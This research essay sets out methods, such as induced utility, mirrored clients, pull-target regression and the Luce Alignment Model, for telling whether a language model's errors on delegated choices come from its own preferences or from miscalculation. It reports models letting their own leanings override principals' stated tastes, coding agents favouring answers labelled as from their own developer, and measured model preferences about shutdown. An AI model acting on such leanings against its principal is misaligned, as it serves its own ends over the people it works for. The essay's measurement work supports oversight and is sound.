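# Telling a language model's own preferences from its mistakes when it chooses for someone else

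## The question and the ideas it needs

Language models now make choices on other people's behalf, for instance when they book travel or divide up a budget. The person or party the model chooses for is the *principal*, and the job is a *delegated task*. Models sometimes choose badly even when the principal has said exactly what they want. Researchers want to know whether such mistakes come from the model's own preferences or only from bad calculation. Many of their tools come from experimental economics, which has long faced the same problem with human subjects. "Preference" here means a stable pattern of choice, whether or not the model feels anything.

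### A budget spent slightly wrong

In an invented example, a client travelling to Lisbon gives a model €100 to divide between museum tickets and restaurant meals. She tells the model that her utility from spending *m* euros on museums and *r* on restaurants is *m*^0.7 × *r*^0.3, which describes her tastes completely. The best split is proportional to the exponents, so the model should spend €70 on museums and €30 on restaurants, but it spends €62 and €38. This lowers her utility by only about 1.4 per cent, equivalent to losing €1.40 of the budget. Since the model did not have to guess her preferences, the €8 shortfall on museums needs another explanation.

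The model may have let its own preference for restaurants affect its choice for the client, or it may have miscalculated. A single error is consistent with both explanations, and only the pattern over many clients can distinguish them. Suppose the same model usually spends about €40 on museums when asked to divide €100 without being told anyone's tastes. If its own preference is causing the errors, they should be towards €40 wherever the client's optimum lies, so the model should spend too little on museums for a client whose optimum is €70 and too much for one whose optimum is €20. A second model that spends €90 on museums when it isn't told anyone's tastes should err in the opposite direction for the Lisbon client. Incompetence in its simplest form would make a model spend too much on museums about as often as too little, with no relation to what it picks when it isn't choosing for a client.

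The relevant measure is therefore the *delegation error*, the signed difference between the model's choice and the principal's best choice (−8 on museums in the example). The sign matters because the average size of the errors could be the same under both explanations.

Mistakes can also be systematic. A model that gets lost in the arithmetic may fall back on an even split, and its errors will then lean towards 50 even if it has no preference for restaurants. A client whose optimum is 45 would help here, because a pull towards 40 and a pull towards 50 would move her budget in opposite directions.

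*Preference leakage* is delegation error caused by the model's own preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the same term for an unrelated contamination problem, in which language models that judge other models' outputs favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge.

Economists have also debated whether people's choices reflect preferences or mistakes. In a public-goods game, each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Each player earns most by contributing nothing, yet many people contribute. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, asked whether the cause was kindness or confusion, and attributed about half of the cooperation to subjects who understood the incentives and gave anyway. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods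 experiments*, had subjects play with computers, so that a contribution helped no other player. They reached a similar result, attributing about half of ordinary cooperation to confusion, but acknowledged that a subject might still contribute deliberately to save the experimenter money.

Researchers still disagree about how many subjects misunderstand public goods games. One team recently reported that, after a compulsory quiz, no more than 4 per cent of its subjects misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 per cent of subjects in one of that team's two studies had passed the quiz and then failed a different comprehension question. The problem has persisted through nearly thirty years of work on people, even though they can take a quiz and earn real money, so it may also be hard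 to solve with models.

### Assigned values and homegrown ones

An experimenter must know the right answer to say which direction an error goes in, and with ordinary tastes the experimenter doesn't know it. The economist Vernon Smith set out the standard remedy in *Experimental economics* (1976), an article on induced value theory. The experimenter gives subjects a value by promising to pay them according to a schedule.

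Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, shows why this works. A buyer trades in a commodity with no use of its own. The experimenter promises to pay *R*(*q*) for *q* units, and each unit costs *p*, so the buyer keeps *R*(*q*) − *pq*. The buyer maximises *U*(*R*(*q*) − *pq*), where *U* is an unknown function describing how much the buyer enjoys money. At the maximum, *U*′ × (*R*′(*q*) − *p*) = 0. If more money is always better than less, *U*′ is above zero, so *R*′(*q*) = *p*. The buyer should therefore keep buying as long as the next unit pays more than it costs. If the first unit pays $5, the second $4 and the third $3, and the price is $3.50, a sensible buyer buys two, however much they enjoy money.

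*Induced utility* carries this idea over to language models. The experimenter writes the client's formula and can therefore calculate the best choice exactly.

Economists call the values that subjects bring with them *homegrown*. Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2011), in *Do people always pay less than they say?*, used the same type of auction to sell goods with assigned and homegrown values. The good with an assigned value was an unnamed item that each bidder could resell to the experimenter at a price fixed in advance. The other was the symbolic adoption of a dolphin through the conservation group WWF, and the experimenters could not see how much each subject valued it. Assigned values let researchers check whether a method measures values accurately. Caputo, Lagoudakis and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing experimental auctions and real choice experiments in food choice*, tested four methods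 and found that one, in which people bid against a randomly drawn price, produced higher valuations of a dozen eggs than the others did. The researchers could not tell from the egg valuations alone which were right. When they repeated the exercise with assigned values, the same method produced the valuations furthest from the known figure.

Induced utility controls a model's choices less than a paid subject's, because the experimenter pays the model nothing and relies on the instruction alone. The auctions of Jacquemet and colleagues offer some reassurance, since subjects with an assigned value bid much the same whether the money was real or imaginary. Bids differed between the two conditions only for the dolphins, which had no assigned value. Smith was more cautious. He thought that telling subjects to act as if profits were real could be informative, but that the results would depend more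 on the experimenter, the subjects and the complexity of the task. All of these vary a good deal in work on language models.

Payment does not remove homegrown values either. Smith's second precept, which he named "complexity", is that people attach their own costs and values to the process of deciding, to the result, and to what other people receive. A subject who finds trading tiresome will trade less than would earn them the most under the schedule, and the experimenter can't observe how tiresome they find it, so their net value remains uncertain. In the Lisbon case, a value attached to the result would be a leaning towards restaurants. A cost attached to the process is harder to classify. A model that cuts its working short is also following its own disposition, but there is no particular reason for its errors to favour restaurants, so they look like incompetence in the data.

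Market experimenters try to suppress such influences by making rewards large relative to the difficulty of the task and by keeping each subject's payoff private. A study of leakage instead leaves the homegrown value in place in order to measure it.

### Choosing for nobody in particular

Measuring a model's own preferences requires a record of what it picks when it has no one else's objective to serve. This is its *free choice*, or unprompted choice, although the model still needs a prompt to produce anything. The prompt has to name the options, put them in an order and ask for the answer in some form, and any of these can change the result. The model may also assume that the request comes from a user with their own tastes, and guess what that user would like.

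Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, estimated how much the form of the question matters. In a small study at a research sprint, he used five question formats to test eight models on 15 outcomes affecting the model's own situation, such as shutdown or the loss of memory between conversations. In one format, the model chose between two outcomes. In another, it gave the rate at which it would trade one outcome against another, and in a third, it predicted its own coming choice. In the remaining two, the model could collect points that came with a penalty, and Hung recorded the level of penalty at which it stopped.

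Three models gave too few usable answers, which left five for the main analysis. Of the variance between models, 87.6 per cent was specific to the combination of model, format and outcome, and only 12.4 per cent would remain if the format changed. In simulated data with no format effect, the first share rarely exceeded 36.5 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Hung calculated that a study would need about 38 formats to rank the outcomes reliably.

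Five models is a small sample, and preferences over shutdown may be less stable than preferences over how to split a budget. Even so, the figure is a strong reason to collect free choices in the same format as the delegated task, because a change of question could otherwise hide a real preference. The drawback is that the quirks of a shared format bias both sets of choices in the same direction, which can make a preference appear where there is none.

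### What "own preference" claims

Economists distinguish *stated* preferences, which people report when asked, from *revealed* preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices. The largest early study of language models' preferences relied mainly on stated ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a written set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to say which outcome it would prefer, and the team swapped the order of the options to average out the effect of position.

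They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give even odds. A gap as large as the square root in the denominator gives about 84 per cent. If one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, those choices are coherent in the sense that they hang together as a single ranking. Coherence rose with the scale of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly drawn triples formed a circle in which the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

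Other teams have found much less coherence. Hung cites work by Mikaelson and colleagues, who wrote trade-off scenarios for AI subjects and found coherent preferences in 10.4 per cent of the combinations of model and category they tested, and none at all in 54.2 per cent. The two studies used different models, outcomes and questions, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause.

Stated and revealed preferences are also hard to separate in language models, because an answer of "A" is both a report and a choice. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) separated them by comparing what models said they liked with what they did while moving through a virtual environment and picking conversation topics. The two correlated reliably. A free choice between museums and restaurants resembles a weak revealed preference, because the choice has no consequences for the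 model. A delegation error is stronger evidence of a revealed preference, because the model departs from an instruction when it makes one.

Here, calling a preference the model's own means that the model has a stable disposition that predicts its choices. The word "own" distinguishes this disposition from the objective the experimenter assigned. Like everything a model does, the disposition depends on training. It also may not operate everywhere, and Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) give the same caution in *Value Leakage* about the values they infer from models' answers and behaviour.

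A model can have an orderly preference ranking that fails to motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94.4 per cent of choices held back from the fitting. They then gave each model writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that, if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Judges who did not know which was which chose the first in 51.2 per cent of decided cases, which is no better than chance. The models were able to do better, since entries written after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8 per cent of their comparisons. Preferences may still leak into a model's choices even where they don't affect its effort, because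 that is a shorter step, but this needs its own evidence.

### Why the answer matters for AI welfare

Researchers on AI welfare study whether AI systems can be better or worse off, and what people would owe them if so. Some policies already rest on measured preferences. Hung notes that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed in November 2025 to question every model before retiring it and to publish the answers. Some Claude models can also end a distressing conversation. NYU (2025), which hosted a discussion of the work, reports that Anthropic and Eleos AI Research, an independent organisation, gathered evidence about Claude 4's apparent preferences through interviews and behavioural experiments, and that both warned against taking this evidence at face value.

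These researchers are drawn to delegated tasks because a model's answers in an interview are weak evidence of its preferences. Training can directly shape what a model says about itself, and the wording of the question can also strongly influence the answer. If a leaning persists after the model is told to serve someone else, it is harder to dismiss as a product of the interview. The absence of such a leaning is weaker evidence that the model has no preferences. A model that follows instructions perfectly may still have strong dispositions that never show in delegated work, just as a vegetarian can order steak for a client without error.

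A positive result would not show that the model feels anything, because the comparison records only choices, and a system with no experiences could make the same ones. Researchers who measure expressions of feeling in models face a similar limit. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Fortune (2026) that a study of such "functional wellbeing" was interesting but left unclear whether AI systems are genuine welfare subjects. The Center for AI Safety, presenting that research, says functional wellbeing can be measured whether or not today's systems warrant moral concern.

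Philosophers disagree about whether welfare requires feeling. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well when the one living it gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, certain goods, such as knowledge, make a life better in themselves. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws on both to argue that wellbeing doesn't require consciousness, and that language agents (AI agents built around language models) already have it. Someone who accepts this could treat preference leakage as relevant to welfare without settling whether models are conscious, but they would still have to show that the model's leaning is a desire. If a model consistently favours restaurants when it plans other people's budgets, that might be a desire, or it might be a habit of output that doesn't matter to the model.

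## Building the comparison step by step

The comparison needs the same model to choose under several conditions. When it chooses freely, its choices show which options a preference would favor. When the task is posed as plain arithmetic, its answers show how well it can find the best option when there is little to prefer. When it chooses for principals with assigned tastes, it makes the errors that the comparison tries to explain.

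Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, built a test with most of these parts. They told models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, without saying what the user wanted. They then worked out which annual interest rate best fitted each model's answers. Next, they repeated the question, this time telling the model which interest rate the user wanted it to apply. At 10 per cent, continuously compounded, $100 now is worth $110.52 in a year, so the model should take the $100 rather than wait for $110, but wait for $111. They tested every whole rate from 1 to 20 per cent, with later sums just below and just above the cutoff.

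They scored this second task by average accuracy, which discards the direction of the mistakes. Suppose a model left to itself applies a 5 per cent rate, so it waits a year for anything above $105.13. If its patience leaks into its choices for the 10 per cent user, it will sometimes wait for $109 or $110 when it shouldn't, but it will seldom refuse $111 or $112. A model that errs equally in both directions could have the same accuracy. The design could detect leakage if the experimenter recorded the direction of each error.

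### Collecting the free choices

The free choices should come from separate conversations, because a model that has just divided a budget may repeat that split when it chooses for a client. Betley and colleagues took this precaution when they compared models' ratings of leisure activities with their later picks. They also asked for each rating in five wordings, four times each.

Repeating each question matters because a language model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls how random it is. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports an experiment with 100 answers per question from each model, at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature of zero makes the output deterministic, but this only hides the variation. A model that would answer 60 slightly more often than 70 will then answer 60 every time. With access to a model's internals, a researcher can skip the sampling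 and read the scores the model assigns to the possible answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses this method and still finds that preferences changed with the way the options were presented.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) reports more encouraging results from sampling nine open-weight models' preferences over air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable choices stabilized quickly, and results varied more between models than between prompt wordings. Hung found large format effects by changing the kind of question, which is a bigger change than rewording it. The wording can therefore vary freely as long as the format matches the delegated task.

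### The same problem as bare arithmetic

In the arithmetic control, the model must choose *x* and *y* to maximize *x*^0.8 × *y*^0.2, where *x* + *y* = 100. The numbers and the form of the answer match the delegated task, but there is no client and the goods have no names. A model that reliably answers 80 and 20 can do the calculation, so any errors it makes when choosing for a client need another explanation.

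Economists have used a similar control on people. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked subjects to value lotteries and also riskless copies of them. The riskless copy of a 10 per cent chance of $25 is a certain payment of 10 per cent of $25. Attitudes to risk can't affect its value, yet subjects made the classic lottery mistakes on the copies too, often just as strongly. Banki and colleagues objected in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* that the similarity between the two sets of valuations came from the 75 per cent of subjects who had got comprehension questions wrong. Oprea replied, in *Oprea response to Banki et al*, that people who made more of these mistakes on the copies also made more on the lotteries, and that this held about as strongly among subjects who had answered those questions correctly. Whoever is right,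 a control is hard to interpret if the subjects didn't understand it. An experimenter can ask a model to restate the objective and the budget, and analyse separately the runs in which it gets them wrong.

Unnamed goods are not perfectly neutral either. Blumer (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, found strong and reproducible preferences among numbers, baby names and invented cities. A model might therefore favour "good A" over "good B", or like the number 70. Randomising the labels deals with the label preference. Varying the budget helps with the number preference, since 70 per cent of a budget of 130 is 91.

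A model may also solve the problem in one setting and fail in another, for reasons unrelated to preference. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave models a sequence of 60 items of various types and let them claim only three types. The best policy is to wait until a type recurs before claiming it. When the items were coloured balls, Claude Opus 4.8 made only 4 per cent of its claims the first time a type appeared. When it had to write a reusable script for each type it claimed, the figure was 99 per cent, although the types appeared in the same order. All four frontier models did similarly worse when they had to write scripts.

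Wang and Xu found the cause by adding intermediate versions. Opus did well on numerical problems that it could claim without writing code, and badly once it had to write code, even if nobody ran it. A study of leakage can similarly vary the names of the goods and the presence of a client independently. If errors appear as soon as a client is added, even when the goods are unnamed, the client's story is probably making the task harder, because a preference for museums, for example, can only affect the model's choices when the prompt mentions museums.

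Another useful check is whether the model can enter an answer it already knows. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) draws on an experiment in which people had to click on a marked point on a budget line. Their average error was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The equivalent for a model is to give it the correct split and ask for it back in the required format.

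### Mirrored principals

In the delegated task, the experimenter assigns tastes to clients at random so that tastes don't line up with names or jobs. If the clients who loved museums all had the same kind of name or job, the model's assumptions about such people could affect its choices. Fish and colleagues tested the effect of names by attaching 36 different ones to the user, and found little effect on the interest rates they measured.

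The principals should also come in *mirrored pairs*, identical except that the weights on the two goods are swapped. One principal has a weight of 0.8 on good A and 0.2 on good B, and the other has 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B. Many calculation errors cancel within a pair. For example, a model that always gives slightly too much to the more heavily weighted good will overspend on A for one principal and underspend on it by the same amount for the other. An error tied to good A itself will not cancel, but it could come from A's place at the top of the list, so the experimenter also has to vary the order of the options.

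### An illustration with two clients

The figures here are invented. The budget is 100, each good costs 1 per unit, and the mirrored clients' optima for good A are 80 and 20. When the model divides the budget for nobody in particular, it spends 65 on good A. Suppose its preference moves each delegated choice a tenth of the way from the client's optimum to 65. It then spends 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 65 = 78.5 on good A for the first client and 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 65 = 24.5 for the second. If each choice instead moves a tenth of the way towards an even split, the model spends 77 and 23.

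| | Client with optimum 80 | Client with optimum 20 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% pull towards 65 | 78.5 (error −1.5) | 24.5 (error +4.5) | +1.5 |
| 10% pull towards 50 | 77 (error −3) | 23 (error +3) | 0 |

In both cases the model spends too little on A for the client who wants a lot of it and too much for the client who wants little, and only the mean error distinguishes the two cases.

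A pull towards the even split is a serious rival explanation, because a small amount of random error can produce it. A model that gets the sum right nine times in ten, and otherwise picks a number at random between 0 and 100, will average 77 and 23. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, make the general point that random noise often produces a systematic bias towards the middle. Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, observed the bias in people. In one of their experiments, which was close to the delegated task, subjects received a utility function over two goods and divided a budget between the goods. In all eight of their experiments with a known right answer, people responded too weakly to the facts of the problem.

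Some language models have shown the same pattern. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, all old models now, on a standard inventory problem. A retailer orders stock before knowing demand, and should order more when the profit on each sale is high. The models tended to order too little when that profit was high and too much when it was low. A preference for medium-sized orders is an unlikely explanation for this pattern. GPT-4o came close to the best orders, while GPT-4 did worst.

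### The shared-term artefact

An obvious test for leakage finds a "preference" in both rows of the table. The test checks whether the model's errors grow as its free choice gets further from the client's optimum. For each client, the researcher would subtract the optimum from the model's choice for that client and from its free choice, then fit a straight line (a regression) predicting the first difference from the second.

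Free choice minus optimum is −15 for the first client and +45 for the second, a difference of 60. With a pull towards 65, the errors go from −1.5 to +4.5, so the slope is 6/60 = 0.1. With a pull towards 50, they go from −3 to +3, and the slope is again 0.1. Replacing the free choice of 65 with any other number would leave the slope unchanged, because both differences from the optimum would shift by the same amount. A model that ignored its clients and produced random numbers would have a slope of about 1, which under this method would be the strongest possible evidence of a preference.

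The optimum is subtracted from both sides of the regression, so the two sides move together whenever choices respond too weakly to the optimum. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) traces this problem to Karl Pearson in 1897 and calls it mathematical coupling. It differs from regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because the first was partly luck.

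The artefact persists when a study uses many pairs of goods with different free choices. Suppose the free choices average 50 with a standard deviation of 15, and the clients' optima are still 80 and 20. A 10 per cent pull towards the free choices gives a slope of 0.10, and a 10 per cent pull towards an even split gives 0.08. A researcher who saw only the 0.08 would probably report it as a preference.

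*Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026), a study of how people move while mentally busy, includes two checks for this sort of artefact. One is to shuffle the data to destroy the relationship being studied, then see how much of the correlation remains. For delegated choices, we can shuffle the free choices among the pairs of goods. The slope would then fall from 0.10 to 0.08 if there was leakage, and stay at 0.08 if there was only a pull to the middle.

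The study's other check, Oldham's correlation, relates the change between two conditions to their average. Applied to choices and optima, it is negative when choices are less spread out than optima. It would be negative in both rows of the table, where the choices are 54 apart and the optima 60 apart. The check can therefore show that choices have moved closer together, but not which value they have moved toward.

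### Calculating the pull target

The repair is to leave the free choice out of the regression altogether at first. If the model moves a fraction *k* of the way from the optimum to some target *t*, then

choice = (1 − *k*) × optimum + *k* × *t*.

Regressing choice on optimum therefore gives a slope of 1 − *k* and an intercept of *k* × *t*, and the pull target is

*t* = intercept / (1 − slope).

Choices of 78.5 and 24.5 give a slope of 54/60 = 0.9 and an intercept of 24.5 − 0.9 × 20 = 6.5, so the target is 6.5/0.1 = 65. Choices of 77 and 23 give the same slope but an intercept of 5, so the target is 50. The researcher compares the target with the free choice only after calculating the target.

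The formula comes from the same simple model that Enke and colleagues use for people. In it, a person combines a noisy idea of the best decision with a default, the decision they would have made before seeing the details. The noisier the idea, the closer they stay to the default. Harder problems may therefore move a language model's choices further, in a direction set by its own preferences. That would still be leakage, because a model with different preferences would make different errors. Enke and Graeber found that writing some of the numbers as algebraic expressions made problems harder and people's answers more compressed. The same change would show whether harder sums move a model's choices further towards 65 or towards 50.

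The calculation becomes unstable when the model is nearly perfect, because it divides by 1 − slope, which is then close to zero. For clients whose optima average 50, the target equals 50 + mean error / (1 − slope). A model with a 1 per cent pull towards 65 has a mean error of 0.15 and a slope of 0.99. If sampling error changed the slope to 0.995, the estimated target would be 80, and at 0.98 it would be 57.5. The mean error of the mirrored pair is safer to use in such cases because it needs no division.

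A target between 50 and the free choice is also ambiguous. If the model has a 5 per cent pull towards 65 and another 5 per cent pull towards an even split, its choices are 77.75 and 23.75 and the estimated target is 57.5. The arithmetic control can separate the two pulls. Suppose the model answers 78.5 and 21.5 when the goods have no names. Subtracting these from the delegated choices leaves −0.75 and +2.25, which matches a 5 per cent pull towards 65. The subtraction assumes that the two pulls add up, and they may not.

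With only two clients, we can fit a line but can't check whether the relationship is linear. Enke and colleagues found that people respond more accurately near "simple points", where part of the problem drops out, such as a wage of zero. A client who cares only about museums would probably be easy for a model for the same reason. A real study should therefore use several mirrored pairs and report whether the pull is the same size across them. Its main analysis should avoid clients whose optimum is close to 0 or 100, because the budget then leaves room for errors in only one direction.

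The experimenter must also know the optimum exactly. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (2026) describes how error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens a regression line. Suppose the clients' true optima were 80 and 20, and the experimenter had to guess them from descriptions, with errors that had a standard deviation of 10. A faultless model would then get a slope of 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9 and appear to have a 10 per cent pull towards the middle. Induced utility removes this risk.

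### Free choices near the middle

The test is uninformative if the model's free choice is close to 50. With a free choice of 52, a 10 per cent pull towards it gives 77.2 and 23.2, while the same pull towards an even split gives 77 and 23, so the mean errors are 0.2 and 0. If individual choices vary with a standard deviation of 5, the researcher needs about 2,500 choices for the difference to be twice its standard error. With a free choice of 65, about 45 are enough.

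It makes sense, then, to screen many pairs of goods and keep those with lopsided free choices. Some will look lopsided by chance, so the researcher should measure them again with fresh samples before comparing them with the pull targets. Another option is to use three goods, so that an even split is a third each and a free-choice share near one half is informative again.

### Allowing for noise

Random variation in the delegated choices does not bias the pull calculation if it averages out to zero, but it makes the result less precise. It also weakens any correlation across pairs of goods between the free choices and the errors, so a low correlation might mean either little leakage or poor measurement.

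*Split-half reliability* helps to tell these apart. The researcher randomly splits the repeated samples for each pair of goods into two halves, calculates the result for each half, and correlates the two sets of results. Suppose the mean errors from the two halves correlate at 0.25. The full set has twice as much data as each half, so its reliability is higher, at 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40. Free choices are usually easier to measure, and their reliability might be 0.90.

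The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. It estimates what the correlation would be with unlimited samples by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation between free choices and mean errors is 0.30, and the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.50.

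The correction does not make weak evidence stronger. With 40 pairs of goods, the 95 per cent interval around 0.30 runs from about −0.01 to 0.56, and dividing by 0.6 widens it to between −0.02 and 0.93. The correction also accounts only for noise that differs from one sample to the next. If the question format distorts every answer in the same way, both halves will share the distortion, and the correction will not remove it.

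More noise usually, but not always, strengthens the pull towards the default. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) proves that it does when the noise is symmetric and adds to the true value, and prior expectations are also symmetric, with a single peak of a suitable shape. Choices close to the limits of a budget won't always meet these conditions.

### Small mistakes are cheap

Near the best split, an extra unit of either good adds almost the same utility, so moving a little money from one to the other barely changes the total. Spending 78.5 instead of 80 on good A lowers the first client's utility by about 0.07 per cent. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error. The second client, whose error is three times as large, loses about 0.57 per cent.

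This flatness makes small errors hard to interpret. A model that stops calculating once its answer is close enough does little harm, and a very slight preference could determine where it stops. Finding an effect this small would be good evidence that the preference exists, but poor evidence that the model would act on it when doing so would cause serious harm.

An experimenter can penalize small errors by telling the model that a choice more than one unit from the optimum is worth nothing to the client. If the pull then disappears, the preference was probably only deciding between options that were almost equally good for the client. Experiments with people give some reason to expect the pull to persist. Enke and colleagues paid a bonus in their budget task only for choices within a window around the optimum, and people still responded too weakly to prices. Raising the incentives tenfold,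 in that task and four others, made little difference.

### Using a second model as a control

A pull target that matches the free choice could still come from a quirk of the shared format, such as a word that attracts larger numbers. The cross-model control addresses this by giving the same tasks to a model with different free choices.

Suppose the second model spends 30 on good A when it has no client. With a 10 per cent pull towards that choice, it will spend 75 and 21 for the mirrored clients, a mean error of −2, compared with +1.5 for the first model. If a cue in the prompt instead drew both models towards 60 with the same pull, each would have a mean error of +1. Over many pairs of goods, each model's free choices should predict its own errors better than the other model's free choices do. The researcher has to correct for reliability here as well, since the second model's free choices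 might predict better only because they are less noisy.

The control requires models that disagree. Huang and Diggans found that models often do, with little consensus across the nine they tested, even about the most probable choices. Models that share a developer or training data may be too similar to be useful for this.

Betley and colleagues used this reasoning when they asked two coding agents to pick the best of several answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models at random. Claude Code favoured answers labelled as coming from Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 over those labelled as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two sets of questions. If both agents had used the label only as a clue to quality, it would be a surprising coincidence that each favoured its own developer. The evidence is weaker for Codex, because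 its underlying model showed no such favouritism in the other tests.

Two models may differ because they have different preferences or because they make different assumptions about what a typical user wants. In the second case, each model would use its own assumptions in both the free choice and the delegated task.

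## A formal model that separates compliance from the model's own utility

We can learn what a language model prefers by measuring its free choices or by working backwards from the choices it makes for a principal. *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) sets out when the second approach is possible. Its Luce Alignment Model describes an AI that sometimes follows the principal's preferences and sometimes its own, and includes a formula for how often the AI does each.

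### Two utilities behind one set of choices

The starting point is the Luce rule, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Each option has a positive utility, and the chance of picking it is its share of the total utility on the menu:

P(*x* from *S*) = *u*(*x*) / *u*(*S*),

where *S* is the menu and *u*(*S*) is the sum of the utilities of everything on it. Suppose a client's utilities are 3 for a museum, 2 for a concert and 1 for a restaurant. When she can have the museum or the concert, she picks the museum three times in five. If someone adds the restaurant, she picks the museum half the time and the concert a third of the time, so the odds between those two are still 3 to 2. This property is *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): adding or removing other options does not change the odds between any two. Seshadri and Ugander (2020),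 in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, note that no other probabilistic model of choice has it.

In the Luce Alignment Model, the principal follows a Luce rule with utility *u*. The AI follows the principal's rule with probability α, and otherwise a Luce rule with its own utility *v*:

P(AI picks *x* from *S*) = α × *u*(*x*)/*u*(*S*) + (1 − α) × *v*(*x*)/*v*(*S*).

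The number α is the AI's *compliance*. *Alignment* is how similar *v* is to *u*. A fully compliant AI (α = 1) chooses as the client would, even if it would choose the opposite for itself. A fully aligned AI, whose *v* is proportional to *u*, also chooses as she would, but at any level of compliance, including zero.

We cannot tell the two apart from data on this client alone, however much we collect. Suleymanov proves that when the AI's choices match the principal's exactly, neither α nor *v* can be identified from them. The difference would appear only when the AI worked for someone with other tastes. With induced utility, the experimenter can easily assign a second client with the opposite preferences. No single *v* fits both clients, so an AI that chooses well for both must be complying.

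### How an extra option reveals the mixture

An AI satisfies IIA if α = 1, if α = 0, or if *v* is proportional to *u*, because it then follows a single Luce rule. In every other case, it violates IIA somewhere.

Suleymanov's first worked example shows why. The three options, *x*, *y* and *z*, could again be a museum, a concert and a restaurant. The principal's utilities are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the same proportions as before. The AI complies half the time, and its own utilities are 1, 2 and 3, so it ranks the options in the opposite order. When it chooses between the museum and the concert, it picks the museum 7 times in 15, which is odds of 7 to 8. When the restaurant is also available, it picks each option a third of the time, so the odds between the museum and the concert become even.

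The odds change because the restaurant takes half the choices when the AI follows its own utility but only one in six when it complies. Most of the choices that still go to the museum or the concert therefore come from occasions when the AI was complying with the client, who prefers the museum.

A researcher doesn't know any of this in advance. In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, the researcher sees only how often the principal and the AI pick each option, which are the second and third columns here:

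| Menu | Principal | AI, choosing for the principal | AI's own choices, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| museum, concert, restaurant | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| museum, concert | 3/5, 2/5 | 7/15, 8/15 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| museum, restaurant | 3/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 |
| concert, restaurant | 2/3, 1/3 | 8/15, 7/15 | 2/5, 3/5 |

The principal's column gives *u* directly, since the odds between two options equal the ratio of their utilities. To find α, let *S* be the full menu and *T* the menu of museum and concert. Write *A*(*x*, *S*) for the AI's probability of picking *x* from *S*, and *P*(*x*, *S*) for the principal's. The AI's *own instability* measures how much its odds between *x* and *y* differ across the two menus:

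Δ = *A*(*x*, *S*) *A*(*y*, *T*) − *A*(*y*, *S*) *A*(*x*, *T*).

It is zero when the odds are the same. In the example it is

1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45.

The *composite instability* makes the same comparison between the AI's choices from one menu and the principal's choices from the other, in both directions, and adds the results:

Φ = *A*(*x*, *S*) *P*(*y*, *T*) + *P*(*x*, *S*) *A*(*y*, *T*) − *A*(*x*, *T*) *P*(*y*, *S*) − *P*(*x*, *T*) *A*(*y*, *S*).

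Here it is

1/3 × 2/5 + 1/2 × 8/15 − 7/15 × 1/3 − 3/5 × 1/3 = 2/45.

Compliance is the ratio of the two, so α = (1/45) / (2/45) = 1/2.

Substituting the mixture into Δ leaves α(1 − α)*K*, because every term that compares a Luce rule with itself is zero. Here *K* is the composite instability between the principal's rule and the AI's own. The same substitution turns Φ into (1 − α)*K*, so the ratio Δ/Φ equals α.

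The last step is to subtract the principal's share from the AI's choices and rescale what remains. For the museum on the full menu, this gives (1/3 − 1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/6. The concert comes to 1/3 and the restaurant to 1/2, so *v* = (1, 2, 3), compared with *u* = (1, 2/3, 1/3).

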